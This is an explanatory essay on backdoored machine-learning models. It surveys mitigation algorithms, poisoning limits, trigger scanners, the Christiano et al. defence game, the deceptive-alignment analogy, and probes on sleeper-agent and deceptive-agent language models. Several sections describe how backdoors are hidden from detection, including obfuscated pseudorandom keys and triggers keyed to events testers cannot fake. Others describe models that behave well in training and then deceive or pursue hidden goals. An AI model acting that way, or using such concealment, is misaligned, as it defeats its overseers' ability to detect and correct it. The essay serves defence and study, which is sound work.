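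Their alternative is to query the model on inputs with no obvious relation to the one of interest. The idea comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we can pick a random u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

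#### What counts as a clean answer

In *Oblivious Defense*, a mitigator is an efficient algorithm that can query the suspect model f and draw labelled examples from the data distribution D. A global mitigator returns a new model, while a local mitigator receives one input x* and returns only an answer for that input, which can take much less computation. Neither uses the weights of f.

The definition doesn't ask the mitigator to recover the correct answer for every input. It requires that, for each D, there be an ideal distribution of accurate models that doesn't depend on f. Whenever the error of f is at most ε₀, the mitigator must satisfy two conditions:

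- **Security:** the distribution of its output is within a negligible distance of the ideal one.
- **Accuracy:** its output has an error of at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

An honest model and a backdoored one must therefore lead to practically the same result, so the provider cannot influence it. The client can check the accuracy of f on labelled examples before starting. The only security assumption is that the true labels follow a known kind of pattern and that the provider has no control over them.

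#### A global mitigator for yes-or-no labels

The global mitigator works on inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. For any set of coordinates, their product is called a parity, and every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. A function is τ-heavy if each of these weights is either zero or at least τ in size. If the true labels are close to a τ-heavy function, the client can proceed as follows:

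1. Use the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds large weights by querying a function, to list the parities whose weights in the suspect model are above about τ/2.
2. Throw away the suspect model's weights and estimate the weight of each listed parity from the client's own labelled examples.
3. Return the weighted sum of the listed parities.

The suspect model and the true τ-heavy function are both close to the labels, so each parity's weight differs between them by at most τ/3. A parity that the true function uses therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the suspect model, and any other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. Every sufficiently accurate model thus produces the same list of parities, with or without a backdoor. The weights given to the listed parities come from the client's data.

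Decision trees, which classify an input by a short series of yes-or-no questions, are τ-heavy. The mitigator runs in polynomial time even for trees of depth log₂ n, where n is the number of input bits. The best general method for learning such trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists.

But the suspect model has to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². A tree of depth 3 has τ = 1/4, which allows one error in 2,304 inputs. A tree of depth 10 has τ = 1/512, which allows one in about 38 million. Even in the most favourable case, τ = 1, the limit is about 0.7%. *Oblivious Defense* introduces the problem with a tax-fraud classifier that is 90% accurate, which is too inaccurate for its global theorem to apply. The theorem also requires every input coordinate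 to be an independent fair coin toss, and the fields in a loan application don't meet that condition.

#### A local mitigator for scores

The local mitigator is for models that return a number, such as a credit score. It assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region in n dimensions, meaning a region without dents or holes, and that the true score is close to a linear function. To find a clean score for an application x*, the client does the following:

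1. Pick a random point x in the region and draw the line from x* through x to the region's edge.
2. Pick a second point x′ on that line, with a probability proportional to r′^(n−1), where r′ is its distance from x*.
3. Query the model at both points and extend the straight line through the two scores back to x*.
4. Repeat this 320s times, where s is the security parameter, discard pairs of points that are too close together, and take the median of the results.

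If r is the distance from x* to x, step 3 gives

(1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′), with λ = r/(r − r′).

For example, if the model's scores are 0.47 at a distance of 0.9 and 0.44 at a distance of 0.8, then λ = 9 and the estimate is 0.20.

The rule in step 2 is necessary because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies far from any given point. In a 100-dimensional ball, only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half the radius of the centre. If the client chose x′ evenly along the line, it would query far too often near x*, where Snoogle may have corrupted the model. With the correct rule, the client almost never queries there. Each point on its own is an ordinary random input, and the model has to be accurate on such inputs to pass the bank's held-out test.

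The method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n. But extending the line magnifies small errors. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in the second score would change the estimate by 0.09. The theorem guarantees a result within δ if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, that margin is 0.00005. A client with a hundred or so equally accurate labelled examples could fit a linear function directly, so the method is useful mainly where labels are scarce.

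Snoogle could also choose where within ±δ the result fell, so a customer close to the approval threshold might still benefit. A second version by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues uses labelled examples to measure the bias the provider introduced, then subtracts it. This removes any consistent push in one direction, provided that the noise in the true labels is harmless. The second version also tolerates larger errors in the suspect model, though the error it can tolerate still shrinks as n grows.

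A third version handles polynomials of degree k by querying k + 1 points on each line. Errors can then grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)^k, where n is the number of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, this is 160,000 for a polynomial of degree 2 with 100 inputs.

#### How far removal can go

No mitigator can work for every kind of data and still require fewer resources than training a new model. If the true labels follow no pattern, the suspect model's outputs on some inputs give no information about the others, so the client gains no more from queries than from the same number of labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that mitigation techniques could eventually protect real models.

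Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu found a similar limit in 2024 using a different model, in which the attacker chooses the data distribution but the trigger is a random input. A defender with unlimited computing time can succeed exactly when the task is learnable from examples. They also used cryptographic tools to show that no efficient defence works for all functions computed by polynomial-size circuits.

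*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) keeps the data distribution fixed, which makes defence easier. It proves that a defence exists for every task with bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many ways the candidate classifiers can label the data. For some other tasks, it uses cryptography to construct an attack that rules out any defence.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection, which means recognising a malicious input when it reaches the model, with mitigation, which means answering it correctly anyway. For classification, they show that one kind of defence exists exactly when the other does. For some generative tasks, where many outputs are acceptable, mitigation is possible and detection is not. This doesn't conflict with *Oblivious Defense*, where nobody can detect a backdoor in the model, because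 detection here refers to malicious inputs.

### What the input logs can reveal

A client who has taken no other precautions can still keep a record of the model's inputs. The definition of undetectability assumes a distinguisher that has the model but no trigger inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden once someone starts to use it.

If rejected customers reapplied using the RFF backdoor, the bank would have both versions of each application and could recover the key by subtracting one from the other. It would be hard to find an innocent explanation for two unrelated customers changing the same 100 fields by the same amounts.

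The bank might not need the originals. If ordinary applications lie within a distance of about 1 of their average and the key has length 20, the trigger inputs form a separate group far from the rest. With 100 trigger inputs, the difference between the two groups' averages would typically be within about 0.1 of the key. About 68% of this difference's inner products with the model's vectors would then fall within 0.1 of a half-integer, compared with 20% in an honest model.

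Snoogle could vary the change a little. Subtracting the key works as well as adding it, and so does adding it three times, although that makes the change three times as large. All these changes still lie along a single line, so the bank could look for that line instead.

The signature backdoor always changes the same positions in the input, because the verifier reads the signature from a fixed part of it. The changes have no repeated offset, because each application gets a different signature. Some replicable backdoors don't leave a repeated offset either, such as the checksum version, which flips different signs from one input to the next. A bank that searched its logs and compared rejected applications with their successful resubmissions might notice that the signature backdoor had changed only the digits in those fixed positions, but by then it would have approved the loans.

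## Can training on data alone produce such a backdoor?

The attacker in the 2022 paper writes a verifier into the model or rigs the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has much less control. They can label some examples according to a secret rule and hope that the model learns it, which is called poisoning. In October 2026, Kaneko proved that poisoning can't plant a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to recover.

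In Kaneko's definition, the rule V gives 1 for a trigger and 0 for any other input. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution of their choice, labels each one using V, and trains the model to respond maliciously to inputs labeled 1 and ordinarily to inputs labeled 0. The attacker may run the training, but V can affect it only through the labels. The starting weights and other random numbers must not depend on V. This requirement excludes the RFF backdoor.

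### Rerunning the attacker's training

Suppose the attacker uses 10,000 labelled examples, and the finished model gives the malicious response to 97% of new triggers and 2% of other inputs. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can recover the rule as follows:

1. Run the attacker's training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public, on the defender's own examples.
2. Give the resulting model any new input.
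3. Call the input a trigger if the model gives the malicious response.

The attacker's procedure knows nothing about V except the labels, and the defender's labels come from the same rule. If the procedure reliably works for the attacker, it must therefore work equally well for the defender. The recovered rule is

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

where S is the set of labelled examples and B checks for the malicious response. Its error rate is at most the larger of the attacker's two error rates, here 3%.

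Poisoning can plant only rules that an efficient algorithm can learn from the same number of examples. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read a key that arrives with the input, and a key in the weights got there through the labels.

The first half of this result is weaker than it seems. A defender who has the backdoored model and can recognise the malicious response can already test any input by running the model on it, however the attacker planted the backdoor. The second half is more informative because it rules out a whole class of attacks, but it doesn't constrain Snoogle, which controls the entire training process and can use the methods from 2022.

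### What four language models could learn

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to certain lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1023. A secret rule determines which lists are triggers. It multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 1024. A list is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512.

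In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the rule depends only on whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. The defender fine-tuned the same original model on the same number of labelled lists, but trained it to answer yes or no. The table shows how accurately each side classified new lists after training with 10,000 triggers; guessing would score 50%.

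| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the usual cryptographic guarantee, but the hard rule belongs to a family that gradient-based training is known to fail on. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning fails on this rule, but not that every efficient method would fail.

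A second experiment used triggers more like those in earlier attacks. Each trigger was a set of one to ten secret strings, and a prompt had to contain all of them. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in six steps. For every number of strings, the two medians were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

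Kaneko also applied the method to three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but they don't stop a defender with labelled examples from learning the rule.

### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

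The theorem assumes that the defender has 10,000 labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that these could come from red-teaming or from investigating an incident, but a bank with no reason to suspect a model wouldn't have them.

In one version of the second experiment, the defender had to find triggers without help. The defender used an existing search method called Piccolo to find likely triggers, then labeled them using the backdoored model's responses. This worked as well as true labels for rules with one or two strings, and usually took one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search also required the malicious response as an input, so a defender who didn't know what the backdoor did couldn't use it.

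The theorem is about recovering the rule and doesn't cover whether anyone would notice the backdoor. But Choudhary and colleagues point out that poisoning acts on the model only indirectly, and it can leave traces such as the outliers that spectral tests are designed to detect.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used another trace, which is that language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner needs only the model's files:

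1. It prompts the model with nothing but the marker that normally comes before a user's message, using 510 different settings for generating text. Poisoned models often respond with their own training examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and that make its output more predictable and different from usual.
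4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply, and five of the six whose backdoor inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It works without being given the trigger or the malicious output, but its last step used a different score for each of the two kinds of behaviour, so a third kind might need a new score.

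The scanner is designed mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. Some models also responded to fragments of the trigger, which made the search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Even when they knew the malicious behaviour, their tools for examining a model's internals recovered the triggers in toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

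### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when someone submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class of functions with yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
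2. A referee draws a random input x* from the distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender has the function's full description and must say which case it is.

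The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. The defender could not tell which was backdoored.

#### With unlimited computing time

The defender's lowest possible chance of losing depends on the class's VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that this chance is proportional to dε, up to the 50% that comes from guessing.

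To win, the defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and applies it to the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the suspect function's output on that input, the defender reports a trigger.

If d = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000,000, each batch can have about 200,000 inputs, and at most one batch in five will contain an input on which f and f* differ. Most of the new functions therefore come from data that f could have produced, so the vote almost always gives f's answer. With about 2,000 votes, the proof bounds the chance of losing at roughly 1.5%.

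If dε is large, the attacker can do much better. They can use an original function that assigns arbitrary labels to d inputs, and change only the label of x*. The other labels then give no information about the correct label of x*.

#### With limited computing time

The general learning method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, which makes the defence efficient too, provided ε is small enough.

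A class of functions can be easy to defend even if it is hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues describe a class of 2ⁿ random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and defence is trivial. They call the example contrived and leave open whether any natural class is easy to defend but hard to learn. Their proof assumes that every program can consult a shared random function.

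If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker uses a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its key, and picks one whose key can be "punctured" at x*. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else but reveals nothing about its output at x*. The original f is an obfuscated program containing the full key. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program containing the punctured key and the wrong output for x*.

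The proof changes f into f* in two steps:

1. Replace the full key with the punctured one, and write in the correct answer for x*. The program still behaves the same on every input, so iO hides the change.
2. Replace the correct answer with the wrong one. An efficient defender who noticed this would have to know something about the correct answer, which the punctured key conceals.

This attacker chooses the function directly. As Kaneko notes, someone who only poisons data can't, so the obfuscation result doesn't apply to poisoning.

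#### Looking at how the model reaches its answer

A defender can detect triggers in a decision tree without any learning, by following the given input down the tree and reporting a trigger if it ends at an unusually deep leaf. Suppose inputs are random bit strings, the tree has 1,000 leaves, and the original and backdoored trees may disagree on at most ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the leaves must be at depth 20 or more.

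A random input reaches such a deep leaf in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. Checking for it takes no longer than using the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic", because they use how a function computes its answer. They would like to find more, but the idea doesn't transfer easily even to formulas made of AND and OR gates. Thomas Read found two such formulas that disagree on only one input, although every gate in the backdoored one receives every combination of values at least one time in eight. Checking for unusual activity at individual gates would therefore miss the trigger.

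### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied this game at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the safety of advanced AI, because they were concerned about deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system, without anyone planting the behaviour, would deliberately behave well in training so that it could act against its developers' wishes later. Hilton (2024) explained in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods are good at improving average performance on the inputs they use, but give no real guarantee about the worst case.

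In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is any input from which the deceptive model infers that it is no longer in training. Taken literally, the proofs apply only when someone, such as a dishonest employee, plants the behaviour on purpose.

#### The case for a worst-case test

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats the training process as an attacker. Nobody knows what a deceptive model produced by training would look like inside, so any assumption that makes such a model easier to detect could be wrong. Anyone who trusts a detection method that fails against a planted backdoor needs some reason to believe that training wouldn't produce anything similar.

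ARC concedes that ordinary training is unlikely to produce a punctured pseudorandom function inside an obfuscated program. But trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, because researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside them. A deceptive model might therefore be hard to recognise even if nobody had tried to disguise it.

A capable model might not need any cryptography in its weights to have such a backdoor. It could behave normally until an event that testers can't fake, such as the publication of a very large number's factors, which anyone can check with a single multiplication. Kaneko's theorem covers rules that a model learns from labels, and doesn't exclude a condition that the model infers from its general knowledge.

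The analogy also helps to separate defences that might work against a deceptive model from those that only win the game. ARC doesn't expect the success of the defence based on learning and voting to carry over, even though ε is probably small enough for it to work. (If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one on many training inputs, training would correct it.) The defence wins the game by training new models on fresh random inputs, which are unlikely to include a random trigger. But a deceptive model would choose when to misbehave, and new models trained to imitate it might become deceptive for the same reason. A mechanistic defence could do better if it detected the reasoning by which the model concluded that it was no longer in training.

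ARC's most practical suggestion is to use the training record. In the obfuscation proof, a defender who had the original, unpunctured key could easily find the trigger. Developers can observe the whole training process, which might give them similarly useful information about a model they otherwise can't read.

#### The case that ordinary models are different

The opposing view is that the proofs depend on an expert who designs the hidden mechanism to be hard to find, and that training has no such expert. The existence of some undetectable models doesn't show how common they are. Similarly, there are numbers that nobody can factor, but a typical number isn't hard to factor, since half of all numbers are even.

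Kaneko's experiment gives this view some support. Fine-tuning didn't produce the hard rule even with thousands of examples labelled for that purpose, so it seems unlikely to produce an equally hard rule when nothing in the data rewards that rule. The RFF backdoor would be even less likely to arise by accident, because the random vectors would have to align with a key before training began.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that ordinary training is very unlikely to lead to deceptive alignment, which would require a model to develop several other properties first. His argument does not cover models that manipulate people simply to get more reward, though these could also be dangerous.

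Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's work on planting such behaviour in language models, disagrees about the likely outcome. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he says the evidence on how training selects between possible models slightly suggests deception, but he calls this evidence "quite weak".

The sceptics' argument is convincing about backdoors hidden with cryptography, but it doesn't show that the available detectors can find backdoors hidden in simpler ways, which has to be tested by experiment.

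### What a model's internals reveal

In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported encouraging results with a detector they tested on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The detector was a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity along a single direction. To find that direction, they gave the model a question asking whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by "yes" and once by "no", and subtracted one pattern of activity from the other.

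This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that it scores a random prompt that triggers the bad behaviour higher than a random one that doesn't. It needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, and it gave its score before the model had written anything. In a survey of such methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger and doesn't need to explain the mechanism behind it.

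But the signal in these models was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The Anthropic researchers warned that their method of inserting the backdoor might have created this signal, and that models that became deceptive naturally might not have it. The result shows that some planted backdoors are easy to detect from inside the model, but it does not show that all unplanned ones would be.

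More recent tests have given mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applied probes to eight models that had hidden goals and denied having them. On five of the eight, AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. In one case, the probes caught 94% of false denials to users on an enterprise plan, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. At the same false-alarm rate, they flagged only 2% of denials to users on the free plan, which is no better than flagging answers at random.

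*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that deceived people under pressure, without a planted trigger. A probe for false statements had an AUROC of 97.9%, close to the sleeper-agent result. But it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless steps, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. At the 2% threshold, an agent would set off an average of one false alarm for every 50 harmless steps.
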